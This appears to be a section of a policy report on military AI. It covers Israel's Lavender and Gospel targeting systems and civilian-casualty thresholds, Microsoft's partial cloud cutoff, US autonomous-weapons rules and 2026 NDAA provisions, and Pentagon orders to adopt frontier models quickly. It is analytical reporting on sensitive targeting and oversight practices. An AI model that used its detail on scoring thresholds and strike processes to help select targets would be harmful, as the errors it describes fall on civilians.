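For a December 2024 investigation, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, who described Gospel as a set of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social media for signs of a tunnel or a rocket launcher. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. If an analyst approves a suggestion, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a list of people and places to strike. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used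 to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day.

The most detailed account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could often changing phones or addresses.

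Someone must then choose the score at which a person becomes a suspect. One officer said his colleagues lowered this threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that Lavender at times flagged police officers and civil defense workers. The training data may have contributed to this. A source who worked with the data science team said the data counted some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives.

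### A commander with a theory

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, considered hiring outside experts such as Palantir but decided to write its own software. The software's main champion was an officer, Yossi Sariel. During a 2019 sabbatical at the US National Defense University, he wrote a book, under a pen name, about using AI to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding targets. Kohavi, another enthusiast, appointed him to command the unit in 2020. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Sariel and other intelligence leaders had also cut Arabic specialists and removed several managers whom they considered resistant to AI.

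This fits Rosen's theory of innovation better than anything in Maven's history does. A senior officer had a new idea, the chief of staff promoted him, and he reshaped the unit around people with the right skills. The Post's account of those years mentions no minister who tried to stop the change, or who pushed for it as Posen would expect.

Most of the known opposition came from other officers. Some former commanders worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit, and one audit found that a language tool was less accurate than a human officer. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, and one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. A commander could therefore approve a target without knowing to ask about AI.

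### From a score to a strike

According to the Israel Defense Forces' own account of the process (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then considers legal and humanitarian factors and decides whether to strike. Before the war, according to the Post, analysts also needed at least two independent sources, and a military lawyer helped validate every target before it entered the bank.

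The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a much shorter process for suspected junior militants early in the war:

1. Lavender gave the person a score above the current threshold.
2. An officer checked that the person was male, often by listening to a recording of his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the person entered his family's home.
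4. Officers compared the estimated number of civilians in the house with the permitted number.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb, to save the more expensive guided ones.

The military's estimates of how many civilians were in a building were often crude. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the usual method. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each one with its prewar level. If use had fallen to a fifth, officers would assume that a fifth of the residents remained in every building, so a house with 16 prewar residents would count as holding about three people. In November 2023, Israel struck a house in Gaza City that had held 16 people before the war but was then sheltering 52. Survivors say at least 42 of them died.

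A soldier told The Washington Post that one version of this software showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less. The case could then go to a commander. Choosing 25 percent rather than 10 was a policy decision, though it probably looked like a software setting. The newspaper did not report who chose the threshold.

### How good the numbers are

Four figures from the Lavender investigation have shaped most of the later debate, and the evidence behind them varies a lot.

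| Figure | Basis | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people flagged | Four of the officers | A peak, which changed with the threshold |
| 10 percent error | Officers' account of an internal check of several hundred names | Depends on how the checkers defined a Hamas member |
| 20 seconds per person | One officer's estimate of his own work | Covers only suspected junior militants |
| 15 or 20 civilians permitted per junior militant | One officer for each number | A limit on expected deaths, not a count of actual ones |

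The limit on civilians has the best support because Kingsley and his colleagues found an order in military records that set it at 20. They also interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and checked the orders with officers who knew their content.

The error rate is harder to interpret. If the 300 names were a random sample, chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points. But the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether the system had made the mistake officers said was most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a relative or a stranger. Lowering the threshold would also probably have raised the error rate, and there is no sign that anyone repeated the check each time the threshold changed.

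The 20-second figure seems to conflict with the Post's finding that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Both may be right, because at least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied between units. The Post also reports that before the war the military required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, that it then reduced this to one, and that some soldiers used none.

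About 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock. If each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent half an hour checking each of the 37,000 people in a little over five days. This estimate is rough because they had other work, including Gospel's suggestions, but it suggests that the short checks reflected pressure for more targets as well as a lack of staff.

The officers also disagreed about timing. Several said the army gave sweeping approval to act on Lavender's output about two weeks into the war. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, the bombing ended about when the approval began.

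Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But in its summary of that work, *Gaza*, it acknowledges that nobody had been able to document when and where the military used them. Later scholarship is also short of evidence. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, a journal article, credits the tools with transforming the tempo and precision of the campaign. The evidence on tempo is strong, but there is hardly any on precision, since 11 officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews.

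### What the military denies

The IDF says it is "completely false" that AI selected targets autonomously or that the military used the tools for unlawful strikes. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. It also says officers assess the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike.

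Much of this denial concerns the written procedure, while the officers described what people did. Three officers told Kingsley that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation that someone was a militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If that is true, those units broke the rules, which Feaver would call shirking. If +972's sources are right about the sweeping approval, the units did what their superiors wanted. The IDF could help show which account is right by publishing how many suggestions its analysts rejected, but its account contains no figures on rejections, errors or review times.

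In response to the *Times* investigation, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, 2023, and defended them as lawful in an unprecedented conflict.

### Who chose the number 20

The military leadership issued the order at 1 p.m. on October 7, hours after the Hamas attack. Israeli procedure had four risk levels, which allowed a strike to endanger no civilians, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had rarely gone as high as 10. The order made 20 the standard and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes at that level themselves, even against the lowest-ranking fighters.

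On October 8 the high command capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and two days later it removed the cap. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024 they needed it for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

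Military lawyers apparently agreed to the higher numbers. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so much expected harm. People much lower in the hierarchy also made some consequential decisions. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

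There is less evidence that ministers were involved. According to four officers, strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or "sometimes the political leadership". But neither Kingsley nor the Post names a minister who approved Lavender, Gospel or the standard limit of 20, and the IDF's description of the process includes no role for the cabinet or the Knesset. Ministers may have discussed these decisions in secret. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also promised on October 7 to turn Hamas's hiding places "into rubble", and Krasner would probably say that this promise was the real decision and that the generals only set the numerical limit.

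But the number of civilian deaths permitted per strike mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. One of the officers gave the example of a strike that kills one intended target and 10 civilians around him. If the target is always a militant, 91 percent of the dead are civilians. If the target is a civilian one time in 10, the share rises only to 92 percent. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws its figure from a classified list of some 8,900 militants whom Israel believed it had killed. The figure is consistent with a high level of permitted harm, but it can't isolate the effect of AI because it covers every kind of attack and the list may omit militants whom Israel had not identified.

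The systems still mattered because they kept the campaign supplied with targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the prewar target bank within days. Without a faster way to add targets, officers would have had far fewer occasions to use their new authority.

The military also ran the main known review. By December 2024, a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes, and no one had faced charges. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations. American officers provided something of an outside check. From November 2023, members of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the method for estimating civilian numbers was dangerously inaccurate.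 Some of +972's sources said American pressure also helped end the mass targeting of junior militants.

### Microsoft switches off part of its service

Unit 8200 wrote its own targeting software but stored some of its intelligence on commercial servers. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The collection held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the military cross-checked such intelligence with its in-house AI systems, so the recordings were relevant to targeting as well as surveillance.

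Microsoft (2025) had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May it said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken the company's terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel did on other companies' clouds.

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, the company's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and never opened the military's files. The records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and they supported parts of the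 article. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. In Feaver's terms, the journalists were the fire alarm, since Microsoft could confirm a problem only after someone had told it where to look.

The cutoff came 50 days after the article. According to extracts of *The Guardian*'s reporting posted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reports that military officials said the unit had backed everything up beforehand. A senior defense source told The Jerusalem Post that the cutoff did not harm operations. Israeli officials had an obvious reason to play down any loss, but their claim of a backup is easy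 to believe because the unit had seven weeks' warning.

Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left the findings unchanged. The company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and has given employees a new way to raise concerns. The head of Microsoft Israel left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

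Microsoft had more control when Israel needed something new from it. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, it considered requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some and refusing others. Two years later, Microsoft could withdraw a service, but it couldn't recall the data or stop a competitor from taking over the work. Losing software that troops were using to coordinate operations would be more serious. Shwartz Altshuler, writing about Israel's dependence on American cloud companies, warns that brigades could suddenly lose the ability to synchronize their forces if a supplier disabled such software. A model built into a command system is also much harder to replace than stored recordings are to move. The Pentagon faced months of work to replace Claude in Maven.

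## The rule on autonomous weapons, from Pentagon directive to defense bill

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy that political appointees issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Congress has never voted on its contents. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to turn much of it into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. By early December that bill did not appear to have become law, so the Pentagon could still change the rule without Congress's approval.

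### What the directive requires

Civilian staff in the office of the undersecretary of defense for policy drafted the directive. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the working group, and Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the directive in November 2012. Pentagon policy calls for officials to renew or cancel directives after ten years, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revised version in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote *The Diffusion of Military Power*, ran the office that handled the revision.

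Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats explained at UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that commanders also exercise judgment when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

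The review a weapon needs depends mainly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets, generally needs approval from senior officials. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, needs no senior review, even if software found the target, ranked it and advised when to fire.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. The best-known are defensive systems under an operator's supervision, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles approaching a ship too fast for its crew to react. Hicks's version also exempted supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

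These definitions leave out the AI systems that have mattered most in recent wars. Maven falls outside the senior review because a person selects the targets. If an American unit had built Lavender, it would also have fallen outside the review, even when the officer's check took 20 seconds.

### One drone, two reviews

Suppose the Army wants a drone to hunt mobile air-defense launchers where the enemy jams radio signals. It would circle over a square 20 kilometers on a side for up to 40 minutes and dive on the first launcher it recognized, without asking anyone. Under the 2023 version of the directive, the drone would go through these steps:

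1. The program office classifies it. The drone picks its own targets and is for attack, so no exemption applies. The office could avoid the review by having an operator select each launcher on a screen, but then the drone would be useless once jamming cut the link.
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve the plan: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the drone will stay within the area and time the commander intends, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
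3. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts, for example by setting out decoys.
4. Before fielding, the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment. They look at the test results, the training and whether operators can understand the controls. Lawyers review the weapon again.
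5. A commander decides to use the drone and chooses the area and the hours.
6. If the Army later retrains the software or wants to hunt a different kind of vehicle, testers must examine the drone again. A large enough change requires another senior review.

Two appointees and one officer decide at each senior review. The deputy secretary, also an appointee, can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The directive gives neither the president nor Congress a role in approving a weapon.

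Much of the human judgment in this example comes at the fifth step. Suppose the square contains three launchers and 200 ordinary trucks, and the software recognizes 90 percent of launchers but mistakes 1 percent of trucks for launchers. If it looked at every vehicle, it would flag 2.7 launchers and 2 trucks on average, so about 43 percent of the flagged vehicles would be trucks. Better intelligence might let the commander search only a quarter of the square, with the same three launchers but only 50 trucks. Trucks would then make up about 16 percent of the flagged vehicles. Reviewers in Washington who approved the drone because of its 1 percent error rate would have approved it for both missions, since the software is the same.

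### The 2026 update

The directive survived the change from Obama to Trump in 2017 with only administrative edits, and Biden's appointees kept its main requirement. This continuity is roughly what Glennon's theory of double government predicts. The 2026 update is evidence against the theory, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the update changes in practice.

By mid-June 2026 the Trump administration had updated the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that a memorandum from Trump called for deploying AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would oversee it or how. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the updated directive would keep autonomous weapons from harming American troops. He also argued that the update would put civilians at greater risk.

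Ambiguity serves the people who deploy these systems, as one expert told the journal, but a vague rule can also reflect an honest disagreement. Paul Lushenko, who studies drone warfare, noted that some people think designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. On that view, the hypothetical drone's limits on area and time count as human judgment because people chose them. A stricter view is that a person must be able to look at the particular vehicle before the drone dives.

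### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill's autonomy provisions keep the directive's phrase about human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They also list what the phrase requires in practice, which the directive had left vague.

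| Requirement | What it could mean for the hypothetical drone |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Someone can follow the drone in flight, at least while the link works |
| A method of intervention or termination | A recall command, plus a timer in case the link fails |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | An operator can take over the steering |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | The screen shows what the drone has detected as well as where it is |
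| Records of target selection data and logic | The drone sends its images and scores back before it hits the target |
| Compliance with the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Lawyers review the drone, as they do already |

Jamming makes several of these requirements hard to interpret. The Army would want this drone because it keeps working after the enemy has cut the radio link, but at that point nobody can supervise it, recall it or take over. If the law requires that people be able to intervene throughout the flight, it removes one of the main military reasons for autonomy. If it requires only a recall function that works when the link does, the Army could comply easily. The Pentagon would be the first to interpret the law, and it would probably choose the easier reading.

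The record-keeping requirement could do more for oversight, because investigators can't judge a mistaken strike without knowing what the weapon detected. But the word "logic" is a problem, because a neural network that recognizes launchers has no list of reasons for an engineer to print out. The Pentagon could store the image, the score and the software version so that investigators could rerun the decision, but perhaps no one can currently explain in full why the network gave a truck a high score. The drone also destroys itself on impact, so jamming could prevent it from sending back any record.

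The text would write the 2023 review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. A new incident repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If the drone locked onto a truck and an operator stopped it in time, the repository should record the incident, which would not appear in any casualty report.

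Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. It also reports a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. How much the lethal-force ban restricts the Pentagon depends on how "appropriate" is defined. The measure forbids letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon without any such qualifier, which leaves the Pentagon much less discretion.

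The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *S. 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the NDAA, has one section on human oversight of the use of force and another that creates a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The new command might matter more in the long run. With its own training and doctrine, it could give officers the career path that Rosen thinks innovation needs. Its leaders would also have an interest in fielding more autonomous weapons, as scholars of bureaucratic politics would expect.

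### The bills behind the text

Most of the committee's language came from a proposal introduced on June 8 by Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. The Republican majority accepted the proposal into the basic text of the NDAA within days. Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the measure to fears raised by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If that is right, a company's refusal to sell on certain terms prompted elected officials to consider a rule they had left to the Pentagon for more than 13 years.

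The bills differ mainly in which systems they cover. The U.S. Senate bill (2026) on Coons's website covers autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities the Pentagon uses, with some exemptions. The secretary would have to categorize each system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to Pentagon personnel and civilians. Operators would need a way to deactivate systems that behaved illegally or in unintended ways. A bill this broad could bring a decision-support system like Maven under the rule.

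Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, focuses on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The committee adopted substantial parts of it. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* sets design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would cover weapons that the directive exempts from senior review. Senator Elissa Slotkin made a separate proposal. The Arms Control Association judges the committee text less specific about protecting people from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills.

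The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still welcomed the committee's version. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* also mentions privacy impact assessments and a requirement for the Pentagon to review and verify different AI models. Reed and Coons seem to have traded some detail for a text that Republicans would accept. That was probably sensible, since a stricter bill with only Democratic sponsors had little chance in a Republican Senate.

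*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House version of the NDAA as generally more favorable to industry and the Senate version as at times more rigid. Representative Don Beyer drafted a separate bill on autonomous weapons, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a week before the House voted on its NDAA. It would require the secretary to ensure "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" over autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The timing suggests Beyer did not think the House version went far enough.

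### Where the bill stands

The NDAA usually passes with votes from both parties, but in 2026 it ran into the Iran war and a fight over voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the main votes:

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | House committee approves its bill | 44–12 |
| June 10 | Senate committee approves its bill | 18–9 |
| June 30 | House votes on terms for debating the bill | fails, 198–224 |
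| July 14 | Senate votes on whether to limit debate and take up its bill | fails, 50–46 (60 needed) |
| July 21 | House votes on new terms for debate | passes, 214–211 |
| July 22 | House passes its bill | 216–212 |

These fights were mainly about issues other than autonomous weapons. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most House Democrats voted against the bill because of the war, and that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. House Republicans also attached the SAVE America Act, which would require stricter identification from voters and had already stalled in the Senate. As a result, many of the senators who wanted a law on autonomous weapons voted to hold up the bill that contained one.

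The Senate returned to the motion to take up the bill on July 27, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the top Republican and Democrat on each armed services committee, which suggests that lobbyists thought the contents could still change. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since called the bill "almost done", though the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists committee and floor documents and no final compromise.

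The Senate provisions on human judgment are still proposals, and it is too early to say which will survive. Presidents signed each of the last five NDAAs in the second half of December, so the date alone is no reason to rule the provisions out. In several recent years, when the Senate had not passed its own version, the committee leaders settled the final text among themselves. Reed is one of those leaders, which should improve the odds for language he helped write. This process also means that a few legislators may decide in private which provisions survive.

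### How Congress can check

Congress can influence autonomous weapons without writing a rule about them. It can withhold money, demand reports, hold hearings and rely on testing offices that it created. These methods have all given it some influence, but each depends on information that the Pentagon largely controls.

Appropriations are in principle Congress's strongest tool, because it can forbid spending on any weapon that skips a review. In practice, a single program is easy to miss in so large a budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, so a $50 million drone program would be less than one part in 20,000 of the total. The committee's draft bill also came late, dated November 15 for a fiscal year that began on October 1. When Congress misses the deadline, it usually passes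 a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding, and it loses a chance to set new conditions. The military operated under stopgap funding for all of fiscal 2025, the first time it had done so for a full year.

The administration asked for part of the defense budget as one-time mandatory spending, which is outside the yearly appropriations process. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of it into the regular bill, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. They justified this as a way to make funding more predictable, but it would also let appropriators review those programs each year.

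Reporting duties are easier to impose. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, so they should have received a notice about the 2026 update. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the fiscal 2025 act would also require the Pentagon to list the lethal autonomous weapons it had refused to approve, those under review, and every waiver with its date. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress enacted this duty. The LawAI commentary on the fiscal 2026 act lists a policy on waivers among the act's notable AI provisions.

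Congress learns from these reports which weapons the Pentagon approved, but it can't judge from a list how well the reviewers did their job. The entry for the hypothetical drone might give the approval date but omit how many trucks the drone mistook for launchers in testing. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, which will probably contain the more useful details. The reporting requirement expires at the end of 2029 unless Congress extends it.

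Legislators know that officials can be slow to answer, so the Senate's NDAA, as Field notes, restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Judging by their titles, several sections of S. 4784 limit travel money for the secretary's office or for the undersecretary for research and engineering, who takes part in the first review of any autonomous weapon. In Feaver's terms this is a mild punishment, but it affects officials personally and doesn't take equipment away from troops.

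Another section would require large AI contractors to notify the secretary of certain security incidents, such as the theft or manipulation of a model. The secretary would then have seven days to tell both armed services committees which model was affected and what the damage might be. Congress would receive these reports even when nobody in the Pentagon had noticed the problem. But a contractor may not see misuse on a classified network, and it may not want to report misuse that would embarrass an important customer.

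Expertise is harder to legislate. Congress closed its technology advisory office in 1995, and members depend on a few aides to interpret what the Pentagon sends them. Members also have little time. The House committee got through about 900 amendments in 14 hours, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), which is less than a minute each, although committees approve many amendments in groups. Hearings have similar limits. When Cameron Stanley testified in May about Maven's role in the Iran war, he gave no error rates, and a member would have needed to know which ones to ask for.

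The operational testing office is supposed to make up for some of this. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the services to judge their own weapons, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The Senate text would give the office new work on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut its funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

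The services run most operational tests themselves, while the office approves the plans and reports on the results. A smaller staff will therefore find it harder to challenge a test that is too short, and length matters a great deal when testing autonomous weapons. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the hypothetical drone made no mistakes on 300 trucks, that limit would be about 1 percent. With only 100 trucks it would be about 3 percent, which in a square with 200 trucks would allow for six mistaken identifications instead of two.

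### Law or directive

The main argument for a statute is that the people in charge can change or drop a directive whenever they want. Carter issued the rule and Hicks revised it without a vote, and the Trump administration has now changed it again. The Barrier Removal Board, which the Pentagon set up in 2026 to waive internal requirements that slow down AI, is another reason to prefer a law, because the board can't set aside an act of Congress. A statute would also commit elected officials to a public position that voters could hold against them.

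The Senate's mostly closed drafting process reduces this democratic advantage. The full committee and six of its seven subcommittees considered the bill in closed session, so voters can read the result but can't see what the committee rejected or why.

The argument against a statute is that Congress may lock in the wrong rules while the technology is still changing. The 2012 directive, for example, had no exemption for systems that defend drones, because few people expected drones to need their own defenses. Hicks added one with a signature, but Congress would have had to amend a statute with the original list. A requirement for manual control could also prove to be a mistake if people who take over in the last few seconds make more errors than the software.

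In principle, Congress could correct such mistakes every year, because it has passed an NDAA annually for more than six decades. But an unrelated dispute could stall a needed correction, as happened with the 2027 bill.

The worry about freezing rules is stronger for technical design than for procedure. A duty to keep records, report waivers and log near misses will still make sense if the software improves, and it would help Congress learn which technical rules it needs. The Senate text includes many such requirements. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is so flexible that it is unlikely to freeze anything. The greater risk is that Congress will approve the phrase and leave appointees to decide what it means, much as they have since 2012.

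Public opinion gives legislators some support for a rule on fully autonomous weapons, and less for a broader one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzes a survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland). The polling company Ipsos conducted it in January 2026, after the researchers had registered their hypotheses. Respondents judged six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a person in the loop, or acted on its own.

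Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Otherwise people did not distinguish much between the uses. The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general, followed by how hawkish they were. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly to support for fully autonomous lethal force.

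Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. That would fit Posen's view that fear of a rival drives adoption, but a survey taken at one time can't show which attitude caused the other.

The survey averaged about 1,000 people per country, so chance alone could move a national percentage by around three points. The agreement across all nine countries is therefore more informative than a small gap between any two. The timing is a more serious limitation, because respondents answered before the United States attacked Iran and before news reports linked AI to strikes there. Support for AI that helps people choose targets may have changed since. At the time, respondents objected most to the kind of weapon that the directive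 already singled out for review. They were more accepting of AI that advises a human decision, which is how the military used Maven in the war that began a month later.

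## The 2026 orders to adopt frontier models quickly

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including security authorizations, testing and contracting. President Trump followed on June 5 with a memorandum, NSPM-11, that also covers the intelligence agencies. By September most Pentagon staff were using a chatbot at work, but the orders had done much less to speed up the testing and certification of models.

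### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War (2026) set out the strategy in a six-page memo dated January 9. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) counts it as one of three coordinated memos from that day. Its main orders were these:

| Order | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | Chief Digital and AI Office | none given |
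| Set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board | Undersecretary for research and engineering | none given |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Chief Digital and AI Office | April 9 |
| Put "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services | Undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment | July 8 |
| Hold first demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects" | Project leaders | July 9 |

The seven projects include GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial chatbots, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

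The 30-day rule is meant to stop the military from falling behind the public. Suppose a lab releases a new model every three months. If the Pentagon needs one month to deploy each model, its staff have the latest one two-thirds of the time. If it needs six months, the lab has released two newer models by the time staff get each one. Hegseth made fast delivery a primary criterion for buying models, so a lab that delivers them slowly could lose to a competitor with a weaker product. He set the same limit for every use, from filling out travel forms to planning strikes.

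Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether "alignment" meant AI systems doing what people want or Pentagon offices agreeing with each other. Either way, he was telling subordinates that he would sooner forgive imperfect alignment than delay.

He backed this up with the kind of monitoring and punishment that principals use in Feaver's model when they expect resistance. Project leaders report every month, and the AI office ranks projects by speed and impact. Any office that refuses to give it data has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Future funding is supposed to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps the mission. Usage is much easier to measure than help to the mission, so program offices have good reason to concentrate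 on usage.

To pay for this, Hegseth planned to draw on existing AI programs, the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve of withheld Pentagon funds. Congress had passed the budget law six months before the strategy was released.

### The "any lawful use" clause

The clause comes from the memo's section on "responsible AI", the Pentagon's existing term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In a speech at SpaceX on January 12, Hegseth redefined the term to mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The memo also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

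Suppose a lab's standard terms forbid using its model to help choose targets. By accepting the clause, the lab gives up that restriction. The limits that remain are the law of armed conflict, other American law and the Pentagon's own rules. (Anthropic refused to give up two of its restrictions, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.)

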